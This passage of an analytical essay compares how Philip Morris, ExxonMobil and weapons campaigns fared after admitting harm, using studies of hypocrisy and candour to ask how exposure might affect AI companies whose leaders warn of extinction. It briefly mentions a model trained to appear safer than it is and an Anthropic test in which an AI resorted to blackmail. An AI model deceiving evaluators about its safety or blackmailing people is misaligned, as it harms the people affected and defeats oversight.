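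The manipulation in this trial is also conduct rather than denial. A company could have put vents in its filters without ever disputing the link with cancer. The nearest equivalent at an AI company might be training a model to appear safer than it is. Users who discovered this would learn something they had not learned from any warning about human extinction, and the trial suggests they would be angrier than if they had only heard about the danger again.

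However, people can be angry at a company and keep buying from it, at least for a while. Smokers who saw the harm warnings were more likely than the control group to try to cut down, but for those who saw the manipulation warnings, the increase was too small to rule out chance. Brennan and colleagues mention a related study in which negative feelings about the industry did predict later attempts to quit, so the anger may affect behaviour over a longer period than eight days.

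### What people do with the news that Exxon knew

VICE News' *Even Republicans Can Be Convinced That Big Oil's to Blame* describes the most direct test for oil, a poll of 1,000 American adults that VICE News and the *Guardian* commissioned in October 2021. Respondents answered some questions, read a short passage and then answered again. The passage said that Exxon had known about climate change as early as 1977, that it had spent decades refusing to acknowledge this publicly and promoting misinformation, and that many people compared its behaviour with the tobacco industry's.

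Among Republicans, the share who held oil and gas companies completely or mostly responsible for climate change rose from 27.8 to 36.5 per cent, and the share who said that the companies had lied to suppress public awareness rose from 38.4 to 48.6 per cent. Because no group read something else, we can't tell how much of this came from people giving the answer that the passage obviously invited. Even with that invitation, just over half of Republicans did not say that the companies had lied.

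The question about responsibility is more interesting than the one about lying. Exxon's knowledge in 1977 did not affect how much its products warmed the planet, except through the delay that its silence caused. Yet after reading about that knowledge, more people held the companies responsible for the warming itself. The share of Republicans who said that climate change does not exist also rose slightly, from 14.7 to 18.0 per cent. That change could easily be noise, because a sample of 1,000 can't contain more than a few hundred Republicans, but it gives no sign that the passage worked by persuading people of the harm.

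The passage accused Exxon both of knowing and of hiding what it knew. If the hiding made readers blame the companies more, an AI executive who has hidden nothing is in a better position than Exxon, but if the knowing did, he is in a worse one, because he has admitted that he knows and nobody needs a leaked memo to prove it. People ordinarily blame someone more for a harm he foresaw than for one he didn't, so it is at least plausible that the knowing increased the blame. A poll could help to settle this by giving one group a version in which Exxon published its research in 1977 and carried on drilling.

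Amazeen, Sovacool and colleagues (2025), in *The “Future of Energy”?*, studied the opposite problem of how well an oil company can defend its image. They divided 1,045 Americans into five groups and showed some of them social media posts with a misleading ExxonMobil advertisement about its commitment to renewable energy. Some of the posts were labeled as advertising, and some participants first read a warning from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. The advertisement changed people's beliefs. The labels helped them recognize it as advertising, and the warning made them less susceptible to it, though not immune. The study doesn't show whether people condemn the harm or the lie, but it does mean that exposure has to compete with the company's reply. An AI company's reassurances might work even on people who know the company is behind them.

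Researchers have not studied most of the oil question. George Mason University's *Fossil Fuel Industry Communication Strategies and Public Responses* summarizes a review of all the peer-reviewed studies published between 1988 and 2025 on how fossil fuel companies communicate about climate change or how the public responds. The reviewers found 64, and only eight of them evaluated public responses. Those eight mostly concerned consumer attitudes and brands, with very little on the outcome most relevant to delegitimization, the industry's "social license to operate", or general acceptance by the public.

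### Why hypocrites who confess get off lightly

Psychologists have tested more precisely how confession affects blame. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) explains why people dislike someone who condemns a wrong and also commits it more than someone who only commits it. It attributes the extra dislike to false signalling rather than to inconsistency or weak will. When a man condemns a misdeed, listeners infer that he doesn't do it himself and think better of him. If he does do it, he has gained their good opinion by deception, and they dislike him more for having fooled them.

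Five studies tested the theory. The first found that condemning a wrong does make people think the speaker is moral, and the second found that it does so more convincingly than saying "I don't do that". In the third, people judged hypocrites more harshly than those who lied directly about their own behaviour. In the fourth, people did not see "honest" hypocrites, who condemn something but admit to doing it, negatively, even though their words and actions still conflicted. In the fifth, people still judged hypocrites negatively when they admitted to an unrelated wrong.

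Jordan told ZME Science (2017) that people rated honest hypocrites as no worse than those who commit the same wrong and say nothing about it. Confession removes only the extra condemnation for pretending to be good, so people still condemn the act itself.

Suppose an AI executive says that racing to build dangerous systems is wrong, and that his company is racing. According to the false-signalling theory, he has not misled anyone about himself, so people should judge him about as harshly as a competitor who raced in silence. If they don't much mind racing, they will condemn him little. If they think it gambles with their lives, they will still condemn him severely for racing, and his admission will spare him only the much smaller added blame for misleading them.

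Few executives have confessed to their own company's conduct in this way. If an executive's files showed that he had overruled his safety staff, he would resemble the hypocrites in the fifth study, who had confessed to the wrong thing. His earlier warnings about extinction would not count as an admission of what he had done.

An executive's warnings might make exposure worse for him. If condemnation is more convincing than self-praise, an executive who speaks gravely about the dangers of careless development gets more credit for caution than one who says his company is careful, and he has more to lose if that credit proves undeserved. Compared with tobacco companies, frank AI companies would then be at less risk from documents about what they believed and at more risk from documents about what they did. This inference depends on the public taking a warning as a sign of good character. "This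 could kill everyone" is a prediction, not a moral judgement, and people who hear it as a sales pitch won't give the speaker any credit to lose.

Executives may also get less benefit of the doubt than the ordinary people in such studies. Dong and colleagues (2021) found that people judge hypocrisy more severely in someone they consider competent, because they see the gap between words and deeds as more intentional and self-interested. The effect held even when the person was competent at something unrelated to the misdeed. People would presumably rate the heads of leading AI companies as highly competent.

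### Why an honest statement of low standards costs more than hypocrisy

Another set of experiments seems to contradict the finding on honest hypocrites. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 people in all, using imagined situations and games played for money. In the basic comparison, one speaker says it is never okay to lie and another says it is sometimes okay. Both then tell equivalent lies, so only the first is a hypocrite.

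People thought worse of the second speaker. In five of the studies, the gap in moral judgement ranged from 0.34 to 0.71 standard deviations, which is smallish to fairly large by the usual conventions of psychology. They also thought worse of him than of someone who had taken no position on lying. Hardly any participants believed that lying is never acceptable, so they were thinking less of the speaker for an opinion most of them shared.

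Huppert and colleagues' explanation is that listeners use a speaker's stated standard to predict what he will do next. Someone who lies after saying that lying is always wrong still seems to care about honesty, so listeners expect fewer lies from him than from a liar who said that lying is sometimes fine.

This can be reconciled with the 2017 result because the two kinds of speaker treat the rule differently. An honest hypocrite says that illegal downloading is wrong but admits he sometimes does it, so he still endorses the rule. The flexible speaker loosens the rule by claiming an exception. Both are candid, but people seem to punish claiming an exception far more than admitting a failure.

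An AI executive can confess to taking a risk or justify taking it, often within the same statement. "Nobody should be taking this risk, and we are taking it" is worded as a confession, and on the 2017 evidence it should do him no harm beyond blame for the risk itself. "Taking this risk is justified, because the benefits are enormous and others would build it anyway" applies a flexible standard to other people's survival. If the later result about lying carries over, his listeners will conclude that he will accept further risks when he finds the reasons good enough, and they will trust him less than a competitor who promises never to release a dangerous model and then does.

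Jakub Pachocki's September essay can be read either way. He sounds like an honest hypocrite when he acknowledges that OpenAI focuses on research he would not want the whole field to greatly accelerate. But his reason is the need to stay at the frontier, and a reader could take that as claiming an exception.

The finding also gives companies an incentive to overpromise. Huppert and colleagues found that speakers, including American government officials, expect to be penalised for admitting a flexible standard, and they suggest that chief executives asked about pay gaps or fossil fuels face the same problem. An AI company that understood this might make an absolute safety pledge it could not keep rather than accurately describe the risks it was willing to run. Disclosure would then reveal an ordinary broken promise, which is much closer to the tobacco case than the public candour of 2026 would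 suggest.

### Announcing the bad news first

Companies have another reason to be candid. Lawyers and public relations advisers call it stealing thunder when an organization announces its own failure before a journalist or an opponent can. In an experiment that Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen published in 2005, people rated a company as more credible when it broke the news of its own crisis than when someone else did. Anthropic's decision to publicize its blackmail test fits this pattern, and a leak of the same result would now have little news value.

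The tactic works only on the bad news that the organization itself announces, so an executive's warning about extinction does not soften the reaction to a failed test or an ignored complaint. It also seems to depend on the audience taking the announcement at face value. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that mock jurors stopped giving a defendant credit for volunteering bad news once the opposing lawyer pointed out that it was a courtroom tactic. Critics have been calling AI companies' warnings a marketing tactic since at least 2023.

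Being candid can also change how a person behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see it better. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this inflated their advice more than those who did not. The guessers discounted the disclosing advisers' advice, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than guessers who were not told. The researchers suggested that disclosure makes advisers more willing to exaggerate, partly because they expect listeners to allow for it and partly because they feel they have already been honest.

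By analogy, an executive who has publicly warned that his product might destroy the world could feel that he has done his duty, and push ahead faster than if he had said nothing. The public might partly allow for his interests but still rely too heavily on his assurance that the next model is safe. Both are guesses based on a game with coins. But in that game the declaration was complete and true and still left people worse off, so we can't assume that an honest admission protects those who hear it.

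### From small wrongs to a risk imposed on everyone

Most of the evidence that confession helps comes from common wrongs, such as downloading music or lying. People who do these things themselves may find it easy to forgive others who admit to them, but participants in online surveys are unlikely to have trained a frontier AI model. Confessed hypocrisy also looks like weakness, and observers tend to be gentler when they attribute a lapse to personal failing. But raising billions of dollars and hiring thousands of people over several years takes sustained, deliberate effort.

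The people judging an AI executive are among those he says he might kill. In the hypocrisy studies, participants read about a stranger whose behaviour did not affect them. In the money games, they could lose a little by trusting a liar, but they knew they were playing. The public has not agreed to take part in AI development, and an executive's admission of risk is partly a warning about what someone else is going to do to them. A driver who tells pedestrians that his brakes may fail, and then drives off, is more honest than one who keeps quiet, but it's hard to see why they would blame him less for the crash. They might blame him more, for the same reason that the news about what Exxon knew may have raised its share of the responsibility. This is an intuition that the experiments described above don't test.

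Uncertainty about the harm has the opposite effect. By the time of the tobacco trials, the industry's products had already killed millions of people, and the oil poll concerned warming that had already begun. An AI catastrophe has not happened, and many people doubt that it will. Someone who thinks the risk is imaginary will see neither harm nor a lie in an executive's admission of it, and will find little to condemn except perhaps exaggeration. A private memo with a high estimate of the danger could matter to that person mainly as evidence that the danger was real. The memo would then be more like an early research result that the tobacco industry had kept from the public in the 1950s than like the tobacco papers of the 1990s, which came out after the science was settled.

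## What happened in other industries once the harm was admitted?

In October 1999, Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro and the largest American cigarette company, admitted on its website that its product kills people. Few companies have made such an admission after years of denial, and what followed is the closest available test of how much an admission protects a company. Philip Morris admitted the harm after the courts had released its papers, while AI leaders began issuing warnings before anyone had forced them to. Its admission came too late to prevent a scandal, but it did show what people still held against a cigarette company once it had stopped disputing that cigarettes kill.

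### What the website conceded

Philip Morris wrote of an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema, and added that there is no safe cigarette. It also wrote that smoking "is addictive, as that term is most commonly used today", according to California Healthline's *PHILIP MORRIS*, a digest of the week's newspaper reports.

Philip Morris was reporting what doctors thought without saying whether it agreed. Matthew Myers, a lawyer for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, immediately said the statement fell "a critical step short". Steven Parrish, a senior vice president, replied that the company was "not going to dispute that smoking causes cancer", but he did not explicitly say that it does. The company did not make clear that it agreed with the evidence on addiction until 2000, after more criticism, according to *Public versus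 internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018).

Philip Morris had been moving towards this position for two years. In October 1997 it told a Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". It also promised to stop debating the question in public, except in lawsuits, so that people would hear a single message about addiction.

The admission also left out much of what the company's scientists thought about addiction. In February 2000, four months after the website went up, Philip Morris brought some of its pharmacologists and psychologists together in an "Addiction Consensus Group". They concluded that nicotine was "not the sole determinant of smoking behavior" and that a smoker's friends, income, education and ways of coping with stress also mattered. In public, the company encouraged the simpler idea that people smoke mainly because of nicotine.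 Elias and colleagues, who based their account on 153 internal documents, think the omission matters because advertisements and other reminders of smoking can set off cravings. If a smoker's surroundings help keep him addicted, the company's marketing and its lobbying against smoking restrictions do too.

The public account of addiction was therefore a half-truth, accurate but misleading because of what it left out. It was fairly mild, since independent researchers were publishing similar ideas about surroundings and habit, and Philip Morris was not hiding a discovery only it had made. Its scientists also had a motive for playing down nicotine, because the company had used the same argument in the 1990s when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate nicotine as a drug. Still, someone who read the website in 2000 would have learned that smoking was addictive, but not that the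 company's advertising might be part of the reason.

### Why executives expected to gain from it

The website appeared three weeks after the Department of Justice filed its racketeering suit. Elias and colleagues found that executives saw two legal advantages in admitting addiction. The first was that a court would be less likely to make Philip Morris pay smokers who sued in future if the company could show it had told them about the hazards. Some industry analysts said at the time that people who took up smoking after the announcement would find it much harder to bring a claim.

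The second advantage was a defense in the racketeering case. Philip Morris argued that the court could find it liable only if its past fraud was likely to continue, and that this was impossible now that it was telling people about the dangers on its website.

Philip Morris executives also hoped to rescue the company's reputation. They told employees that "society gives an organization permission to operate—and society can take that permission away" (McDaniel and Malone, 2015, *What Is Our Story?*). Losing that permission is close to what delegitimization means, and the company responded to the threat with a plan called "societal alignment". The company would use opinion research to find out what people expected of a responsible tobacco company, then develop and publicize programmes that met those expectations. In practice, it mostly adapted programmes and positions it already had, and ignored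 expectations that would have interfered with selling cigarettes.

Philip Morris began an older plan for dealing with its opponents, Project Sunrise, in 1995 and meant it to run for about a decade. Researchers who studied 600 internal documents about the project concluded that the company wanted to split the tobacco control movement by befriending the people and organizations it considered moderate. In a 1996 document, the company discussed how to "drive a wedge between anti-groups", according to TobaccoTactics' *Project Sunrise*. Admitting the harm would help with this, because a health group can more easily meet with a company that accepts the science.

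Newspapers put the cost of the 1999 image campaign at $100 million when it began, and later accounts put it at $250 million. Philip Morris's spending on corporate advertising peaked at $317.5 million in 2000, more than three times what it spent advertising Marlboro that year, according to *Tobacco Companies’ Public Relations Efforts*, a chapter in a 2008 review by the US National Cancer Institute. The Marlboro figure leaves out price discounts and other promotions, which took up more than half of the marketing budget. The early television commercials were about charity, such as helping flood victims and women escaping domestic violence. In June 2003 the company first ran a series of commercials sending viewers to its website for information on the health effects of smoking. It had announced in November 2001 that its parent company would be renamed Altria.

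### What the company said in court

Philip Morris continued to contest in court what it had conceded on its website. Friedman (2007), in *Philip Morris's website and television commercials use new language to mislead the public*, compared the website with the company's statements in tobacco trials and found that in litigation it still maintained that nobody could prove smoking causes disease or is addictive. Friedman worked for an institute that supports lawsuits against the industry, and she hoped that lawyers for smokers would use the comparison. Some lawyers had already shown juries the mismatch repeatedly, and several of those juries awarded very large punitive damages. She suggests that the mismatch influenced them, though weeks of evidence about a dying smoker could also anger a jury.

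The company's filings in the racketeering case complicate this account. Congressman Henry Waxman, a Democrat, had his party's committee staff read what the five largest manufacturers told the Justice Department in 2001 and 2002, when false answers could have brought penalties. Waxman (2002), in *Tobacco Industry Statements in the Department of Justice Lawsuit*, quotes their replies, which come down to this:

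| Company | Does smoking cause disease? | Does second-hand smoke? | Is nicotine addictive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | Yes, without qualification | Not shown | Denied, though it called smoking addictive |
| R.J. Reynolds | It "may contribute" in some people | Not established | No direct answer |
| British American Tobacco | Yes in the everyday sense, but nobody has established how | Not established | No direct answer |
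| Brown & Williamson | Yes in its "best judgment", though others may differ | Not established | It can be, on the Surgeon General's 1988 definition |
| Lorillard | It can, by a statistical standard, but a stricter one exists | Not demonstrated | Said it lacked the information to answer |

Philip Morris did repeat its public admission on smoking and disease in the federal case, the only one of the five to do so without hedging. Friedman's finding fits lawsuits by individual smokers better. In those cases, a company can accept that smoking causes lung cancer and still deny that it caused a particular smoker's cancer. R.J. Reynolds told the Justice Department that it had never admitted that smoking had caused "a specific disease in a specific person". A general admission can do a company very little harm if each victim still has to prove his own case from the beginning.

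Philip Morris was much less forthcoming about its own conduct. It denied that it "controls" the nicotine in its cigarettes, although William Farone, its former director of applied research, had described in 1996 how it did so by adjusting the tobacco blend, filters, paper and ventilation holes. It also denied that second-hand smoke causes disease, yet it presented public health officials' opposing views on its website without mentioning that it disagreed.

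Philip Morris later contradicted itself about light cigarettes. Between 2003 and 2005, it ran a television advertisement telling smokers that lights were no safer than regular cigarettes. Yet after the 2006 racketeering judgment, it routinely argued in about a dozen lawsuits that Marlboro Lights reduce the risk of cancer, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *philip morris uses chemical industry consultants to perpetuate light cigarette myth*. The advertisement and the legal argument were both public, so anyone could find the contradiction by comparing them, without a leaked memo.

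The website failed as a defence in the racketeering case. Judge Kessler concluded that the companies "have not ceased engaging in unlawful activity", a finding the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids later quoted. The website may have been a better defence against individual smokers, since companies could now argue that a customer had been warned and had made an informed choice. This argument is similar to the older defence that everyone had always known the risks.

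### Words without deeds

Health organizations could have welcomed the admission and claimed victory. They mostly treated it as a promise that the company now had to keep. On 3 November 1999, 26 health, religious and education groups published an open letter to Philip Morris's chief executive, Geoffrey Bible. "Your public admission brings with it the responsibility for action", they wrote. As the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Advertising Campaign Launched; Philip Morris Must Change* (1999) reports, they asked the company to:

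- drop its lawsuit against the FDA and stop opposing reasonable regulation;
- end all marketing that affects young people;
- make it harder for children to buy cigarettes;
- say in its youth advertisements that smoking kills and is addictive.

These demands would have made little sense while Philip Morris still disputed the science. Once the company admitted that smoking causes cancer, its critics no longer had to prove it and could ask why a company that knew of the danger was suing the regulator.

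A year later, David Davies, a vice president of Philip Morris's European business, told the World Health Organization that smoking causes lung cancer and is addictive. He also said that the company was proud of its products and had no legal responsibility for people who said cigarettes had injured them. "We should not be responsible for their choices," he said. Myers (2000), in *Statement*, called this one of the most callous remarks a corporation had ever made about health. He pointed out that Philip Morris still opposed higher tobacco taxes, advertising restrictions and comprehensive regulation of its products.

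Davies might have sounded less callous if he had denied the danger, because a man who thinks cigarettes are harmless can be proud of them without seeming cruel. Hammond and Rowell similarly objected that the companies had grudgingly accepted a few facts that were beyond reasonable doubt but still aimed mainly to sell more tobacco to more people.

### Trust, regulation and morale afterwards

Philip Morris's favourability rating rose from 23 per cent in 1997 to 39 per cent in 2000, and from 19 to 45 per cent among people aged 18 to 34. A poll in September 1999, a month before the website went up, found only 26 per cent favourable, so most of the rise probably came afterwards. By January 2004, 58 per cent of people thought the tobacco industry was acting more responsibly than in the past. But in a Harris poll that year, Americans still ranked tobacco last of 15 industries for public esteem.

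The improvement is hard to credit to the admission, because the company spent most of the money publicizing its charity. The National Cancer Institute's review describes an experiment in which young Californians saw Philip Morris advertisements about either its community work or preventing youth smoking. Both kinds of advertisement improved their opinion of the company by similar amounts, and worked best on people who did not know that it sold cigarettes. In a related study of 218 young adults, more than a third did not connect Philip Morris with tobacco, and some confused it with makers of light bulbs, screwdrivers or stomach medicine.

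There is a little evidence that candour also helped, though it comes from Philip Morris's public relations firm, which was assessing its own client's campaign. The firm surveyed people after the 2003 advertisements for the website and found that 55 per cent gave the company a favourable rating for how it addressed tobacco issues. The firm also advised that other messages would do little for the company's reputation until it acknowledged the health risks.

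Philip Morris reversed its position on regulation. In March 2000 it won the fight that the 26 groups had asked it to abandon, when the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the FDA authority over tobacco. The company then campaigned for a law to regulate cigarettes, partly because regulation would make it look responsible and help it in court. Congress passed such a law in 2009, which Altria supported and its main rivals opposed. The law gave the FDA power over ingredients and marketing claims but barred it from banning cigarettes outright or removing all their nicotine. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 23 per cent in 2000 to under 12 per cent in 2022. Health researchers mostly credit taxes, smoke-free laws and restrictions on marketing, many of which the companies had fought.

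Philip Morris's employees found the company's new position hard to follow. Internal notes from 1999 describe them as "confused" about its official stance on health. The company told them it had focused on the little that was not known about smoking and disease, and now accepted that what was known was enough. It did not tell them that its own scientists had recognized the danger for decades. Employees in focus groups disliked the advertisement about light cigarettes, and one asked, "Why are you trying to get rid of our customers?" Others took the new message more seriously than management had intended. When Philip Morris invited ideas for reducing youth smoking, employees sent in about 200, and the company gave awards for three. The rejected ideas included supporting a minimum smoking age of 21, fining shops that sell to children, and shutting the cigarette factories.

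It is unclear whether the admission lowered morale. In a 1998 survey, staff gave the statement that morale was good only 2.3 out of 5, but the company was then still denying the harm and losing in court. McDaniel and Malone found no later score to compare with it.

In October 2000, the chief executive of Philip Morris's American cigarette business set up a task force of 23 senior employees and consultants to work out what a responsible Philip Morris would look like. *The Big Why* (McDaniel and Malone, 2012) follows the task force's notes over the next nine months. Members kept asking what good the company did, and at several points wrote "Why do we exist?" They considered the pleasure of smoking as an answer but were uneasy about it. They discussed showing advertisements only to adults who had already chosen to smoke. They also discussed apologizing for the past, as members of a public focus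 group had wanted, but noted that an apology would look insincere unless the company changed how it did business.

None of this survived. The task force dropped the apology, and after senior managers reviewed its draft principles, a promise to make marketing less visible became one to "responsibly market our brands to adults who choose to smoke". The priorities it finally recommended were second-hand smoke, cigarette litter and the management of suppliers. By then its members had agreed that the company's contribution to society was its return to shareholders. If those notes had leaked in 2001, they would have been embarrassing even though they didn't contradict anything on the website about cancer. They show people who accepted that their product kills and couldn't say what purpose it served.

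### ExxonMobil discovers risk

ExxonMobil changed its position gradually, without a single announcement like Philip Morris's. In 2000 it ran an advertisement in the *New York Times* titled "Unsettled Science". Rex Tillerson became chief executive in 2006, and in early 2007 Kenneth Cohen, the vice president for public affairs, told the *Wall Street Journal* that society knew enough to say "the risk is serious". The company also said it had stopped funding the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank known for disputing climate science.

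Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, then both at Harvard, studied what replaced the doubt in *Rhetoric and Frame Analysis of ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2021). They collected 180 of the company's documents on climate change, including those of Exxon and Mobil before their 1999 merger. These were 32 internal papers, 72 scientific publications and 76 advertorials, which are paid advertisements laid out like opinion columns. They used software to find words that appeared unusually often in the advertorials compared with the other documents, and topic modelling to find groups of words that tend to appear together. They then read the advertorials to see how the company described the problem and who it said should solve it.

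Supran and Oreskes found that ExxonMobil had come to rely on the words "risk" and "demand" in public. Because a risk may never happen, the company could speak gravely about the "risks" of climate change without saying that its products were already causing it. Talking about demand shifted responsibility to consumers. In its scientific papers and internal documents, the company had treated warming as a result of burning fossil fuels. Its advertorials instead attributed emissions to people who needed energy, and presented ExxonMobil as the company that met their needs and would supply the technology to clean up afterwards. Supran and Oreskes compare this with the way tobacco companies blamed smokers for choosing to smoke.

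An advertisement and a scientific paper would use different words even if the same honest person wrote both, so the differences in vocabulary in the 2021 study prove less than the contradiction the same researchers reported in 2017. They had found that about four in five of ExxonMobil's internal documents acknowledged that people were warming the climate, while about four in five of its advertorials cast doubt on it. The 2021 study also did not measure whether readers believed the new story, and the company dismissed the study as part of a litigation strategy against it. But oil companies' lawyers did use the argument about demand in court. At a 2018 hearing in San Francisco, a lawyer for Chevron accepted the scientific consensus on climate change and told the judge that the way people live, rather than the production of oil, was driving emissions up.

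In September 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* published an account of internal ExxonMobil papers from Tillerson's years as chief executive, which New York's attorney general had obtained in an investigation. The papers showed that while the company publicly acknowledged the risk of warming, its executives discussed how to reduce public concern about it and played down findings that could hurt the business. ExxonMobil said the papers had been taken out of context. Less than a month later it agreed to buy another oil producer, Pioneer Natural Resources, for nearly $60 billion. The disclosure gave material to people suing the company but did no visible damage to its business.

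### Weapons whose harm nobody denied

Campaigners against landmines faced almost no denial of the harm. Armies laid mines because they maim people, and manufacturers described this in their sales literature. But most people did not know who the victims were. In the mid-1990s, the International Committee of the Red Cross estimated that mines were killing or injuring about 2,000 people a month, most of them civilians and many in countries where the war was already over.

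Six organizations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Surgeons described the amputations they were performing, and survivors travelled to meet diplomats, including Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs. The campaigners also addressed the argument that armies needed mines. In 1996 the Red Cross published a retired British brigadier's study of 26 conflicts since 1940, which found little evidence that mines had been decisive in any of them.

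In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price argued that the campaign succeeded because campaigners tied the new demand to a rule governments already accepted, that a weapon must be able to distinguish soldiers from civilians. They also shifted the burden of proof, so that governments had to justify keeping mines. These governments had concealed nothing about what mines do, but their use of mines conflicted with a principle they had signed.

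Some disclosure of hidden facts also helped. In 1997 Human Rights Watch published *Exposing the Source*, which named 47 American companies that had made landmines or parts for them. Several had supplied ordinary electronic components. People already knew that mines were harmful, but hardly anyone had known that Motorola, a mobile phone maker, was involved. Motorola and 16 other companies promised to have nothing more to do with mines.

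In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty banning antipersonnel mines, and more than 160 eventually joined. Most of the countries that made mines have stopped. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five countries that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving because they felt they might need mines again.

The campaign against nuclear weapons has taken much longer and achieved less. Governments had even less reason to deny the harm, since a nuclear deterrent works only if the enemy believes in it, but they still denied part of it. American officials played down radiation sickness after Hiroshima, and in the 1950s they assured people living near the Nevada test site that the fallout was safe. Scientists and volunteers in St Louis responded by collecting children's milk teeth and measuring how much strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, they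 contained. In 1961 they reported that the amount had risen in children born during the 1950s. Two years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. Historians also credit fear after the Cuban missile crisis, but the teeth had helped parents see that a danger everybody knew about in general could affect their own children.

The later push to ban nuclear weapons copied the landmine campaign. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke alongside doctors and relief workers, who explained that no aid agency could cope with even one nuclear explosion in a city. This changed the subject from military strategy to what would happen to people. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but none of the nine countries that have them has joined. The world's stockpile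 is far smaller than it was in the 1980s, mostly because Washington and Moscow negotiated cuts long before the treaty.

### Where the contradiction goes

After Philip Morris and ExxonMobil admitted the harm, both still faced charges of inconsistency, but over different things. Philip Morris had once contradicted its private memos about cancer, and now its arguments in court contradicted its own website. ExxonMobil disputed the science less openly, so critics turned to whom it blamed and what its executives were still doing in private. In the case of weapons, governments' actions contradicted the rules they claimed to follow. If AI follows the pattern, critics will keep looking for inconsistencies and will use the leaders' warnings as a standard to hold the companies to. Alex Bores was already doing this when he contrasted OpenAI's lobbying with its talk of safety.

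Philip Morris became more popular even while its lawyers were contradicting its website, and ExxonMobil kept growing. A contradiction between a warning and a legal filing has to be explained to people, while a memo about selling an addictive drug is easy to understand. So the new contradictions may be easier to find than the old ones but less damaging.

Philip Morris's task force spent nine months trying to say what good cigarettes did, and failed. An AI company can point to software, medical research and help with everyday work, and many of the people judging it will be customers. In this respect AI is more like oil than tobacco, so the argument that companies are meeting public demand should work well for it. An executive who says that society wants these systems and must decide how to manage the risks is already close to ExxonMobil's position after 2007.

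Critics of AI also can't present survivors of the catastrophe they fear, as the landmine campaign could with amputees. People whom AI has already harmed, for example through fraud or a faulty medical decision, can describe that harm, but a listener may not see how it relates to extinction. The baby teeth are a more useful precedent, because the strontium in them was a small, measurable sign of a much larger danger. An incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face could serve as a similar sign if outsiders had enough detail to understand what went wrong.

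The weapons campaigns also suggest that exposure works best when the activity is easy to give up. Most governments found that they could do without landmines, though some that signed the treaty changed their minds once they felt threatened. Nuclear powers have never thought they could do without their bombs, despite decades of testimony from survivors. The US and Chinese governments now treat advanced AI as a source of national power. Even if disclosure convinced most of the world that nobody should build such systems, the result could be another treaty that the countries building them decline to sign.

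## If they believe the danger, why do they build?

An executive who warns that AI could kill everyone but keeps building it may not believe the warning, may believe it and have a good reason to build anyway, or may believe it and be reckless. If he doesn't believe it, his company could be hiding a damaging message in which he tells a colleague that talk of extinction is nonsense but good for business. If he does believe it, no such message exists, and only documents about his conduct could hurt him.

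### The warning as a sales pitch

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in 1953. The cigarette companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI companies, he argues, talk about a much larger harm that has not happened, which makes the harms their products already do look small. His main example is the EU's AI Act. In early 2023, the politicians negotiating it were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of the extinction statement in a speech, then praised the voluntary rules American companies had drawn up. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

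The order of events doesn't show that the warnings caused the change. The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such requirement. If the executives meant to steer the EU away from regulating their own companies, they partly failed. Kayser-Bril doesn't insist that they conspired, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it. His argument is stronger in the case of Elon Musk, who signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and set up xAI the same month.

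In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport calls such warnings "doom trolling". He compares an Anthropic report on AI systems that improve themselves to a glossy report from Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe what they write, the only moral course is to stop at once and put every resource into stopping the others, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

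Anthropic has the most to gain from talk of catastrophic risk, because it markets its caution as well as its software. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk the company's marketing department and thinks that slowing frontier AI development would protect the companies already at the frontier. Quartz likewise read Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay as partly "a positioning statement".

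On this reading, the concealment gap is the reverse of the tobacco companies', because the executives are calmer in private than in public. Exposing it would show people that the executives had frightened them for money, but also that the people closest to the technology thought it fairly safe. The scandal would therefore deprive campaigners of much of their argument for stopping AI development.

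### Evidence that they mean it

Sam Altman wrote about extinction in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. That May, he wrote in an email to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be kept from developing AI and that someone other than Google should do it first. The email was private until their later lawsuit, and it matches what he was saying publicly at the time. But it doesn't quite settle whether he was sincere, because he was hoping for Musk's support, and Musk has since alleged in court that Altman echoed Musk's fears to get it.

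In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. The research paper he co-wrote that year was about practical accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, so it shows more an early interest in safety than a belief in doom.

Meta and Nvidia have mostly dismissed the risk of extinction from AI, as has Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, who in 2018 called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". If predicting extinction were good for business, the richest technology companies ought to be doing it, so these dismissals are good evidence against the claim that the whole industry invented the risk as marketing. They are weaker evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI, which began as small companies that needed to attract researchers and legislators' attention. Nvidia, by contrast, sells chips to everyone and has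 no need to seem more responsible than its rivals.

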